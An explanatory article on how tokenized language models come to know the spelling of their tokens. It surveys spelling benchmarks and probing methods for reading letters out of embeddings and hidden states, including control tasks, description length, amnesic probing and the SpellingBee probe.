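# How character-level information is encoded in the hidden states of language models, and how probing reveals it

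## How language models read text as tokens, and why their spelling is a puzzle

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. For most well-known models, including GPT-4 and Llama, a separate program first cuts the text into tokens, chunks that are often a whole word or a large part of one. It passes each token to the model as a single number, so the model never receives the letters. Yet many of these models can correctly spell out a word they receive as one number. Since 2021, researchers have been trying to find out where this ability comes from, mostly by training small classifiers, called probes, to identify a word's letters from the vectors (lists of numbers) that a model computes internally.

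### From letters to numbers

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens. Developers finalize it before they train the model, and most build it with byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts with single characters or bytes. It finds the most common pair of neighbouring units in a large sample of text, merges them into one new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary, the list of units, reaches a chosen size (about 100,000 entries for GPT-4). Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay split into several.

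GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into *str*, *aw* and *berry*, an example from *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026). The split changes with capital letters, a leading space or preceding punctuation. The tokenizer's vocabulary has 11 tokens for "apple" that differ in such details, each with its own number, so a model has to learn the spelling of "apple" many times.

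Suppose the vocabulary lists *str* as number 812, *aw* as 95 and *berry* as 20,417 (the numbers are made up). For *strawberry*, the model receives 812, 95, 20,417. It uses each number only to pick a row from a large table. That row is the token's embedding, a learned vector, often with thousands of entries, which is the same in every context. Nothing in the number 20,417 indicates that the token has five letters or begins with *b*. The numbering is arbitrary, so shuffling it across the whole vocabulary and reordering the rows of the model's tables to match would not change what the model computes. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (Liu, Garrette and colleagues, 2022) calls such models "character-blind".

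The table starts out random. If an embedding carries any trace of its token's letters after training, then training put it there.

### Through the layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of similar layers. At every token position the model keeps a vector, which begins as the embedding, and each layer adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, and writing $t_i$ for the token number at position $i$ and $E$ for the embedding table:

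$$h_i^{(0)} = E[t_i], \qquad h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

The term $a_i^{(\ell)}$ is the output of the layer's attention part. Attention assigns a weight to the current position and each earlier one, then combines information from them according to those weights. Only attention moves information between tokens. The term $m_i^{(\ell)}$ is the output of the feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and its value after a given layer a hidden state. Because layers add to the sum rather than overwrite it, information in the embedding can survive many layers, although later additions can also cancel or obscure it.

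To predict the next token, the model uses the last layer's hidden state at the last position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model outputs a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

When a model spells "berry", it outputs the token *b*, then the token *e*, and so on. Each letter is a vocabulary entry with its own arbitrary number, so the link between the token *berry* and the token *b* isn't built in. The model has to learn it from text, just as it has to learn the link between an English word and its French translation.

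### Word position and output position

In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the prompt *The last letter of the word "cat" is*. The word position is the token whose letters are in question, *cat*. The output position is the final token, *is*, from which the model has to predict *t*.

Information about the letter *t* might be in the vector at *cat* or in the vector at the output position, and it means something different at each. In GPT-style models, attention runs only backwards, so the vector at *cat* can draw only on *cat* and the words before it. Acharya and colleagues made use of this with a second sentence that contains no question: *The word "cat" appears in this sentence.* Only *The word "* comes before *cat* here, so any letter information in the vector at *cat* must come from the embedding or from what the layers routinely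 add, since no question has prompted it. At the output position of the first prompt, the same information may have come from *cat* through attention, or the model may have assembled it there in response to the question.

A word of several tokens complicates this. Its word position is by convention its last token, which for "strawberry" is *berry*. The embedding of *berry* contains nothing about the *s* in *str*, and only attention can bring that letter across. (In some other models, such as RoBERTa and the reading half of T5, attention runs in both directions, so that a word's vector also takes in the text after it.)

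### The "spelling miracle"

Liu and colleagues began studying spelling because text-to-image systems of 2022 often misspelled the words on the signs and stamps they drew. They suspected that the problem lay in the text encoder, the component that turns the prompt into vectors. To test spelling, they built WikiSpell from Wiktionary words, sorted by frequency in a large web corpus. Given a word, the model must output it with a space between adjacent characters, and an answer counts only if the whole output is correct.

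They compared three families of models. T5 and PaLM receive tokens, while ByT5 receives raw bytes, which for English are effectively letters. For the T5 and ByT5 figures below, they froze the encoder and trained the rest of the model on example spellings. They did not train PaLM on spellings but gave it 20 examples in its prompt. Model sizes are given in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

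| Model | Input | Parameters | Most common 1% of words | Rarest 50% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 Base | tokens | 250 million | 14% | 29% |
| T5 XXL | tokens | 11 billion | 66% | 65% |
| PaLM | tokens | 8 billion | 84% | 69% |
| PaLM | tokens | 62 billion | 99% | 97% |
| PaLM | tokens | 540 billion | 100% | 99% |
| ByT5 Base | bytes | 300 million | 97% | 97% |
| ByT5 XXL | bytes | 13 billion | 98% | 98% |

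ByT5's ability to spell is unsurprising, since it only has to copy its input. PaLM's scores are more surprising. Liu and colleagues named the phenomenon the "spelling miracle" because a model has to infer a token's spelling solely from the contexts in which the token appears.

The smallest T5 spells common words less accurately than rare ones because of how words are split into tokens. T5 reads 87% of the most common words as single tokens, which hide their letters completely, whereas it reads rare words as several shorter pieces. When Liu and colleagues trained all of T5 XXL on spelling, including the encoder, its score rose from 65% to 90% on rare words but only from 66% to 68% on common ones. The pieces of rare words recur across training examples, so the model can memorise how each is spelled. A single-token word from the test set never occurs in the training examples, so the model can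 spell it only if it learned the spelling earlier, from ordinary text.

The comparison does not isolate size, because PaLM and T5 also differ in design, training text and how the researchers tested them. The three PaLM models offer a cleaner comparison, and most of their gain comes between 8 and 62 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues concluded that robust spelling, above 99%, needs more than 100 billion parameters, and even then mainly occurs in English. The largest PaLM spelled 63% of Thai words correctly. The size threshold now looks too high. According to *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer* (2025), Gemma2-9B, with about 9 billion parameters, spells 97.4% of 814 single-token English words.

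### Spelling without knowing the letters?

A language model that can spell a word may still be unable to say whether the word contains a given letter. Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2024), in *CUTE*, tested open models of 7 to 132 billion parameters and found that they spelled common words very well, but that their accuracy fell sharply when they were asked whether a word contains a given letter. The same models did well at saying whether a sentence contains a given word, so misunderstanding the task cannot explain the failure. Editing showed a similar gap. When asked to insert one element after every instance of another, Command-R+ scored up to 72.8 percentage points lower with letters than with words. Edman and colleagues suspected that models spell well because their training data contains text resembling the spelling task. If so, models may spell a word somewhat as if reciting a sequence,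 which would not necessarily give them access to its individual letters. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that models also often fail to name the letter at a given position in a token, even though they spell whole tokens accurately.

In *CharBench*, the largest test of this kind, Uzan and Pinter (2025) drew 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a text corpus and told seven models to answer with only a number, which left the models no room to write the letters out first. On average, the models counted the occurrences of a given letter correctly in 77% of cases. They gave the index of a letter's first occurrence correctly in 44% of cases, and of its last in 32%. GPT-4o, the best of the seven, scored 89%, 65% and 63% on these tasks.

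The counting score probably overstates how well the models count letters. Most letters in short words occur once, so a model that always answered "1" would often be right. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that several recent small open models score close to the 33% expected from guessing, and that the Gemma and Qwen models among them answer "1" most of the time.

Newer models have closed part of the gap, and the letter-presence failure of 2024 has nearly disappeared in mid-sized ones. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. Given four worked examples, every model of 20 billion parameters or more correctly answered at least 96% of the letter-presence questions on English words. Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 did so even with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The smallest model,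 Qwen3.5-2B, scored 77.5%.

Counting the letters in a word is still harder. With no examples and no reasoning, the models counted correctly for 97.7% of English words that were a single token, but for only 46.2% of words cut into six or more. Gemma 4 counted 11 letters instead of 10 in "undeclared", which its tokenizer cuts into *unde*, *cl* and *ared*. Words with more tokens are also longer, so the number of tokens may not be the cause. Larni and colleagues attribute the errors to letters being packed inside tokens. Their evidence comes from random strings of the same lengths as the English words. Tokenizers cut these strings more finely, at 1.9 characters per token against 3.2, and where accuracy differed significantly between the two, the models nearly always did better on the random strings. But across all their tasks, accuracy differed significantly in only 25 of 197 comparisons, and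 the explanation is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect score on words whose letters are all packed into one token. Uzan and Pinter found a related but weak pattern in GPT-4o. The model locates a letter less often when the token that holds it is longer (a correlation of about −0.25), while the number of tokens in the word hardly matters.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, avoid much of the difficulty. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested models on turning text into a letter-by-letter typing log and on working out the final text from a log of keystrokes. GPT-4 scored 90% on the first task and 0% on the second. GPT-5 scored 99% and 100%, but it used about 1,000 tokens per problem, compared with 22 for GPT-4. Models like GPT-5 split words into single characters in their written reasoning, which makes each letter a token that attention can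 reach directly. When Hou and colleagues cut the reasoning budget of another OpenAI model, o4-mini, from high to low, its accuracy at restoring text with disguised letters fell from 47% to 20%.

Writing the letters out still leaves the puzzle of where the model gets them. To write the *b* of *berry*, it has to get the letter from a vector that began as an arbitrary row in a table. One question is whether an outside observer can read a token's letters from the model's internal vectors, and if so, at which layer and position. Another is whether the model uses that information when it answers. A yes to the first question does not settle the second, because a vector can hold a letter that no later layer uses.

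## What a probe is and what its accuracy can show

A probe takes one of a model's vectors as input and predicts a property of the token or word it represents, such as its letters. Training adjusts only the probe and leaves the language model unchanged. If the probe predicts letters well, something in the vectors must allow it to, but it is hard to work out what. Most of the general tools come from computational linguists who looked for grammatical properties such as part of speech. Yonatan Belinkov surveyed this work in 2022.

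### Training a probe for the letter y

Take the question "Does this token contain *y*?" A linear probe multiplies each entry of the vector by a learned weight, adds up the products, and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p(\text{yes} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here $h$ is the token's vector, $w$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. The probe predicts yes when $w \cdot h + b$ is above zero. The weights define a direction, and the prediction depends only on how far $h$ lies along it. When there are more than two possible answers, such as which of the 26 letters comes third in a token, the probe has one set of weights and one constant per answer. It computes $\text{softmax}(Ah + b)$, where the matrix $A$ stacks the weights and $b$ is now a vector of the constants.

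An MLP probe (multi-layer perceptron) puts one or more hidden layers in between. With one hidden layer, and leaving out constants, it computes

$$\text{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h))$$

where $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose that a token contained *y* exactly when either the first or the second entry of its vector was positive, but not both. No weighted sum of the two entries can separate these tokens from the rest, whereas a small hidden layer can.

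Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know*, trained one MLP probe per letter on the embeddings of several models. For *y*, they took every token made up of English letters and labelled it by whether it contained a *y*. Only about 12% of English words do, so a probe that always answered no would be right about 88% of the time. To prevent this, they discarded tokens without *y* until the two groups were the same size. They trained the probe on about 80% of the remaining tokens and tested it on the held-out 20%.

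Training usually minimises the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$ over the training tokens, where $p$ is the probability the probe assigns to the right answer. Kaushal and Mahowald reported an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of the probe's yes answers that are right) and recall (the fraction of tokens containing *y* that it finds). On their balanced data, guessing scores about 50 out of 100.

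### Why even random vectors contain the spelling

A token such as *berry* is always spelled the same way, and no two tokens have the same embedding. Anyone with the embedding table could therefore look up which token a vector belongs to and write down its letters. This would work just as well if the table contained random numbers. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) points out that the probability of drawing the same random vector twice is zero.

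Information theory, founded by Claude Shannon, puts this precisely. The mutual information between a property $T$ and a vector $R$ is

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. In a balanced set of tokens, the question about *y* has an uncertainty of one bit. The vector determines the token and the token determines the answer, so no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is one bit. That holds for trained embeddings, for random ones, and even for the arbitrary token number. By this measure, training adds nothing.

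Pimentel and colleagues similarly concluded that the vectors BERT, a Google language model from 2018, computes for a whole sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. In their view, a perfect probe would provide insights about language but none about the model. A perfect probe for letters would not provide insights about language either, because a list of the vocabulary already gives every spelling.

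Actual probes are imperfect because they learn from a limited number of examples, and this makes them informative. Accuracy on the training tokens shows very little, because a probe can memorise those tokens even if their vectors are random. A linear probe on vectors with $d$ entries can fit any yes/no labelling of $d+1$ vectors, unless the vectors are specially aligned. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has embeddings with 4,096 entries, so a linear probe could memorise arbitrary answers for about 4,000 of its tokens, and a large MLP probe could do so for many more.

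If the vectors are random, what a probe learns in training doesn't help it with held-out tokens, because the vector for *berry*, for example, has no relation to the vector for *merry*. When Kaushal and Mahowald trained their probes on random embeddings as a control, the probes scored between 47 and 54 on held-out tokens. A score far above that on a model's real embeddings shows that the vectors of tokens with *y* have something in common that the other vectors lack.

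Such a score is more convincing when the held-out tokens differ from those in the training data. If ten of GPT-4's 11 tokens for "apple" are in the training data and the eleventh is in the test data, a probe may get the eleventh right because its embedding resembles the others. Kaushal and Mahowald therefore kept all tokens with the same dictionary form on the same side of the split. This matters even more for hidden states, because one word yields a different vector in every prompt. A random split of the vectors would put the same words on both sides, so researchers have to split by word.

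### Control tasks and selectivity

When the same words occur in training and test data, a researcher can try to measure how much memorising contributes to a probe's accuracy. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to do this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed the vectors of ELMo, an early language model, for part of speech, using sentences in which every word carries one of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

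| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP probe does almost as well on meaningless tags as on real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers its accuracy on the real tags and makes memorising much harder. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not reliably help.

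Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising the word, which is easier there. The same could happen with letter probes if their training and test words overlap, so accuracy might fall from one layer to the next only because the word has become harder to identify.

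Pimentel and colleagues objected to the method. The best possible solution to a control task, they noted, is a lookup table that repeats the tag it saw in training and guesses the most frequent tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity thus means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. They recommended using the most accurate probe available, however complex, because its cross-entropy $H_q(T \mid R)$ gives the tightest lower bound on the mutual information:

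$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

This advice is of little use for letters, because the quantity to be estimated is already known. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that many researchers who prefer simple probes really want to know how easily a property can be extracted, and they called for a rigorous definition of that ease. Their own results show why one is needed. In theory, BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information about part of speech as fixed word vectors do, but their estimate for BERT was lower in six of eleven languages because the probes had only finite data to learn from.

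A probe's score on a control task also depends on the vectors it is given. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite. The paper explains that random tags are easier to learn when words are easy to identify from their vectors, so success on them may not reflect only the probe's own learning.

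### Description length and usable information

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. In their scheme, Alice has a list of vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. Writing $z$ for the labels and $h$ for the vectors, the total length is

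$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(z_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, block $i$ ends at example $t_i$, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. The better the probe predicts a label, the fewer bits that label costs.

Suppose Alice wants to send the answers about *y* for 1,000 tokens, half of which contain the letter. Without a probe, each answer takes one bit, so she sends 1,000 bits. If, after the first 100 answers, the probe gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 for each remaining token, the other 900 answers take $\log_2(1/0.9) \approx 0.15$ bits each, and the total falls to about 237 bits. With random embeddings, the probe can do no better than a probability of 0.5, so the total stays at 1,000 bits. Each token has a single embedding and appears on the list only once,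 so for token embeddings the total measures how well the probe predicts tokens it has not seen, without a separate held-out test.

Because words recur in running text, a probe can eventually predict random tags by memorising which tag goes with each word, but description length still reflects how much it has to memorise. At ELMo's input layer, Voita and Titov's MLP probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones only 173. An alternative code, which directly counts the complexity of the probe, gave 267 and 163 kilobits. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of ten probe designs, while description length was never shorter for them. Applied to letters, description length could distinguish two layers whose probes end up equally accurate if one probe needs far fewer tokens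 to reach that accuracy.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the definition of information itself. They start from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, for example all linear probes, and ask how much a vector helps the best of them:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$$

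$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$ is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ achieves with the vector, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest without it. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, their difference equals Shannon's mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which in Shannon's sense contains all the information in the plain text but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Under their definition, decryption creates usable information, whereas no processing can increase Shannon's mutual information.

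A layer of a language model can do something similar. In the made-up pattern from earlier, *y* depends on exactly one of two entries being positive. A linear probe cannot read *y* from the embedding, but it can read it from the next hidden state if the first layer computes a new entry that is positive for exactly the tokens that fit the pattern. The letter may also be stored in the layer's weights, which then act as the decryption key, rather than in any simple form in the embedding. So a linear probe can become more accurate from one layer to the next even if no information about the letters arrived from another position.

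The held-out test is still necessary because the definition uses the best predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ for the whole population, and a model's vocabulary is finite. If $\mathcal{V}$ includes a network large enough to store an answer for each of 50,000 tokens, even random embeddings would have a full bit of usable information about *y*.

### What a split without shared words leaves open

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* used linear probes to predict how many times a letter occurs in a token or word, without a control task. The paper argues in an appendix that none is needed, because no word or token appears in both the training and test data. It adds that the count cannot be inferred from a token's identity alone, and that a single linear layer without a constant term has little capacity to memorise.

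Hewitt and Liang noted that accuracy on a control task cannot exceed the share of test words that also occur in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. If no words are shared, the control task can only yield chance accuracy, so running it would show nothing new about memorising.

The appendix goes further and claims that a probe has no basis for predicting the count unless it decodes features of the characters. This doesn't follow, because other properties also correlate with letters and carry over to new words. About 12% of English words contain a *y*, but Kaushal and Mahowald put the share among adverbs at 85%. A probe that recognised adverbs and predicted a *y* in all of them would be right about 85% of the time on adverbs it had never seen, without any information about spelling. Word length is another such property, since longer words tend to contain more of any letter. Using a simple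 probe doesn't rule out reliance on such properties, because a single direction may well separate adverbs from other words.

Standard selectivity does not detect the problem either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, still describes high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. But when the training and test sets share no words, the control score stays at chance whatever the probe relies on, so even a probe that only recognised adverbs would look selective.

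A more useful control preserves the suspected correlation but removes any other relationship between the hidden states and the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control on a different problem. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when an experimenter patches them in. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position alone. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes in the main analysis outscored this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

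For letters, one could shuffle the answers about *y* among tokens with the same part of speech and length. Adverbs would still carry a yes 85% of the time, but no longer the right ones. Whatever the real probe achieved beyond this control could not come from those two properties. *Conditional probing* (2021) offers another route, by measuring the usable information that a vector adds to a baseline. With part of speech and length as the baseline $B$, the quantity of interest would be

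$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B, R)$$

In practice, researchers train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the vector. Both methods account for only the properties that the researchers thought to include.

### Readable but unused

To find out whether a model uses the letters that a probe can read, researchers have to change the vector and watch the output, which is called an intervention. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this for grammatical properties in BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the direction it had found. For a single direction $w$, this means replacing the vector $h$ with

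$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{w^\top w}\, w$$

They then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. They measured how well BERT could still predict words from the altered vectors. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction before | Word prediction after | After removing random directions |
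|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named-entity type | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |

Elazar and colleagues tested how removing information about each of six properties affected word prediction. A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always giving the most common answer, yet removing this information did not harm word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information did severe damage, far more than removing random directions. Across the six properties, they found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal, though six cases are too few to rule one out. The phrase result alone shows that a property a probe can read may be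 irrelevant to the output.

The experiment altered only BERT's final vectors, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase information. The effect of removing letter information may also depend on the layer. An unchanged output does not prove that the model makes no use of a letter, because the procedure removes only what a linear probe can find, and a later feed-forward layer might still use information that is encoded nonlinearly.

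A drop in performance after removing a probe's direction is ambiguous as well. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can put weight on unrelated entries of a vector even when separate entries represent the property and suffice for perfect accuracy. Training favours a wide margin, the distance between the probe's boundary and the nearest examples. If the unrelated entries happen to separate those examples correctly, using them widens the margin. The probe's direction then includes some of the unrelated entries, so removing it damages the information they represent.

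Imagine vectors with just two entries, one for "contains *y*" and one for "is an adverb", each 1 for yes and −1 for no. Suppose the probe for *y* has learned a weight of 1 on the first entry and 0.5 on the second. Removing its direction gives:

| Token | Before (*y*, adverb) | After (*y*, adverb) |
|---|---|---|
| happily | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 0.4) |
| often | (−1, 1) | (−0.6, 1.2) |
| yellow | (1, −1) | (0.6, −1.2) |
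| table | (−1, −1) | (0.2, −0.4) |

"Happily" and "often" had the same adverb entry before the removal, but one entry is now three times the other. A later layer that uses only the adverb entry would receive distorted input, so the model's output could change even if the model never used the *y* entry. Kumar and colleagues observed such side effects in trained text classifiers. When they removed a property that a classifier did not use, the classifier either became less accurate or began to depend on that property.

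Elazar and colleagues had expected the removal to destroy some other information as well. To check, they gave BERT the correct label back and retrained its prediction layer. For the 12 parts of speech, word prediction recovered fully. Removing dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical role, had taken out 738 directions, and word prediction recovered only to 73.8%, so the procedure had destroyed other information too. Removing random directions does not test for this kind of damage, because a random direction is unlikely to line up with the direction for adverbs. If a model spells worse after an experimenter removes the directions for *y*, the experimenter still has to check whether information about part of speech survived.

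## Spelling out whole tokens from their embeddings

Naming all of a token's letters in order is harder than saying whether it contains a *y*. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, built a probe for this task and called it SpellingBee. It is a small language model in its own right, a six-layer transformer that outputs one character at a time. Its only information about the token is the token's frozen embedding, which it receives in place of a first character. The probability it gives to a spelling $w_1 \dots w_n$ is a product over the letters:

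$$P(w \mid e) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid e, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

For *cats*, the probe predicts *c* from the embedding, then *a* from the embedding and *c*, and so on. During training, it always receives the correct earlier letters (a method called teacher forcing). During testing, it receives its own earlier predictions instead. It picks the most probable character at each step and cannot revise earlier choices, so an early mistake can cause errors in the rest of the word.

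### Scoring a spelling

Itzhak and Levy report the percentage of test tokens that the probe spells without any error, called exact match. For partial credit they use chrF, a score that Popović (2015), in *CHRF*, proposed for judging machine translation. It compares runs of neighbouring characters, from single letters up to runs of six. Precision $P$ is the share of runs in the output that also occur in the correct answer, and recall $R$ is the share of runs in the correct answer that also occur in the output. Both are averages over the six run lengths, and chrF combines them:

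$$\text{chrF}_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P \cdot R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is the ordinary F1 score, and a larger $\beta$ gives recall more weight.

One of SpellingBee's mistakes was to spell *metals* as *metrys*. Leaving out the marker for the space before the word, the comparison looks like this:

| Run length | Runs in each string | Shared runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | m, e, t, s | 0.67 |
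| 2 | 5 | me, et | 0.40 |
| 3 | 4 | met | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3 | none | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | none | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | none | 0 |

The average share is 0.22. Both strings have six letters, so precision and recall are equal and chrF is 0.22 for any $\beta$, or 22 on a scale of 0 to 100. The score is low even though four of the six letters are right, because chrF depends mostly on matching unbroken runs of letters.

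### Results with and without similar words

Itzhak and Levy probed four models: two sizes of RoBERTa, which is trained to fill in hidden words, GPT2-Medium, and AraBERT-Large, an Arabic model. RoBERTa-Base has 125 million parameters, and the other three have about 350 million each. For each model, they trained the probe on 32,000 tokens and tested it on 1,000 others, then averaged the scores over ten random splits.

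They also trained probes on filtered data to keep related tokens, such as *dog* and *dogs*, from appearing in both the training and test sets. The similarity filter removes the 20 training tokens whose embeddings are closest to each test token. The lemma filter removes those tokens and every training token that shares a dictionary form with a test token.

| Measure | Training data | RoBERTa-Base | RoBERTa-Large | GPT2-Medium | AraBERT-Large |
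|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | No filter | 27.3% | 31.8% | 32.9% | 40.9% |
| Exact match | Similarity filter | 15.7% | 18.2% | 17.9% | 21.9% |
| Exact match | Lemma filter | 15.7% | 17.7% | 16.5% | 19.5% |
| Exact match | Random embeddings | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| chrF | No filter | 44.7 | 48.7 | 51.6 | 62.3 |
| chrF | Similarity filter | 32.7 | 35.1 | 36.4 | 46.0 |
| chrF | Lemma filter | 32.6 | 34.8 | 35.2 | 43.9 |
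| chrF | Random embeddings | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The paper's best-known result is that a probe can spell up to a third of the vocabulary from the embeddings alone, and Acharya and colleagues still cite it in this form in 2026. That figure comes from the unfiltered data. With the lemma filter, the probe spells between a sixth and a fifth of the tokens.

The true figure may lie between the filtered and unfiltered scores. The unfiltered score is too high because the probe can reuse the spelling of a near-identical token. But embeddings might also lie close together partly because they encode similar spellings, in which case the filter removes the examples from which the probe could learn how spelling is encoded.

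The unfiltered score can be misleading, as a comparison on whole words shows. CharacterBERT, a variant of BERT, computes each word's input vector from its letters, which should make its vectors easier to spell from than RoBERTa's. Without a filter, however, the probe spelled 43.0% of words exactly from RoBERTa-Base's vectors and only 28.2% from CharacterBERT's. With the lemma filter, the order reversed, with 12.9% for CharacterBERT and 9.9% for RoBERTa-Base. Because CharacterBERT's vectors are computed from letters, its low score also suggests that vectors may contain spelling information that the probe cannot learn to decode from 32,000 examples.

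The probe spelled short tokens much more accurately than long ones. Without a filter, it correctly spelled most RoBERTa-Large tokens of two to four characters, while with the similarity filter it could spell hardly any of six or more. It did better on frequent tokens too, but these tend to be short, and Itzhak and Levy could not tell whether length or frequency matters more. Token length may explain the high scores for Arabic, since AraBERT's tokens contain fewer characters. Itzhak and Levy also consider the possibility that Arabic's rich system of word forms makes spelling more useful for a model to learn.

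### How much the probe fills in by itself

SpellingBee is trained on 32,000 spellings, so it learns a good deal about which letters follow which. For example, it can write *u* after *q* without any help from the embedding. In principle, this knowledge could greatly reduce the information it needs from the embedding. Identifying one of the roughly 309 million six-letter strings takes about 28 bits, but a probe that produced only strings from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need fewer than 16.

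Itzhak (2021) explains in his master's thesis, *Models In a Spelling Bee*, that he used the control with random embeddings because some of the score might come from what the probe learned in its own training. The control probe learned English letter patterns, producing *providers* for "Copy", *seasons* for "summit" and *complexement* for "prolific". These outputs are words or plausible imitations of words, but they are unrelated to the tokens. The probe did not spell a single test token correctly, so knowledge of letter sequences is not enough by itself.

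The control cannot measure how much the probe's knowledge of English spelling adds when an embedding provides a few clues, because random vectors provide none. Suppose an embedding revealed only that a token is capitalised and begins with *Cath*. A probe that has learned English spelling patterns might well complete it to "Catholic", which would count as an exact match even though half the letters came from the probe.

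SpellingBee's errors suggest it fills gaps in this way. With the lemma filter, it spelled "Catholic" as *Cravital*, "prolific" as *promistic* and "voicing" as *relicing*, keeping the beginning or the end and inventing a plausible remainder. It spelled "CLOSE" as *DEFIC*, keeping little more than the length and the capitals. Itzhak and Levy examined 100 errors and found that the vast majority overlapped substantially with the right answer, for example in the first letters or capitalisation.

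GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, is a better control than random numbers here because its vectors reflect which words occur near each other, and so contain plenty of information about meaning and some about grammar. SpellingBee spelled only 2.0% of words from GloVe vectors without a filter and 1.6% with one, so this information and a knowledge of English are not enough for it to spell well. The clues in RoBERTa's embeddings must therefore be more closely tied to the letters themselves, or at least much richer than those in GloVe.

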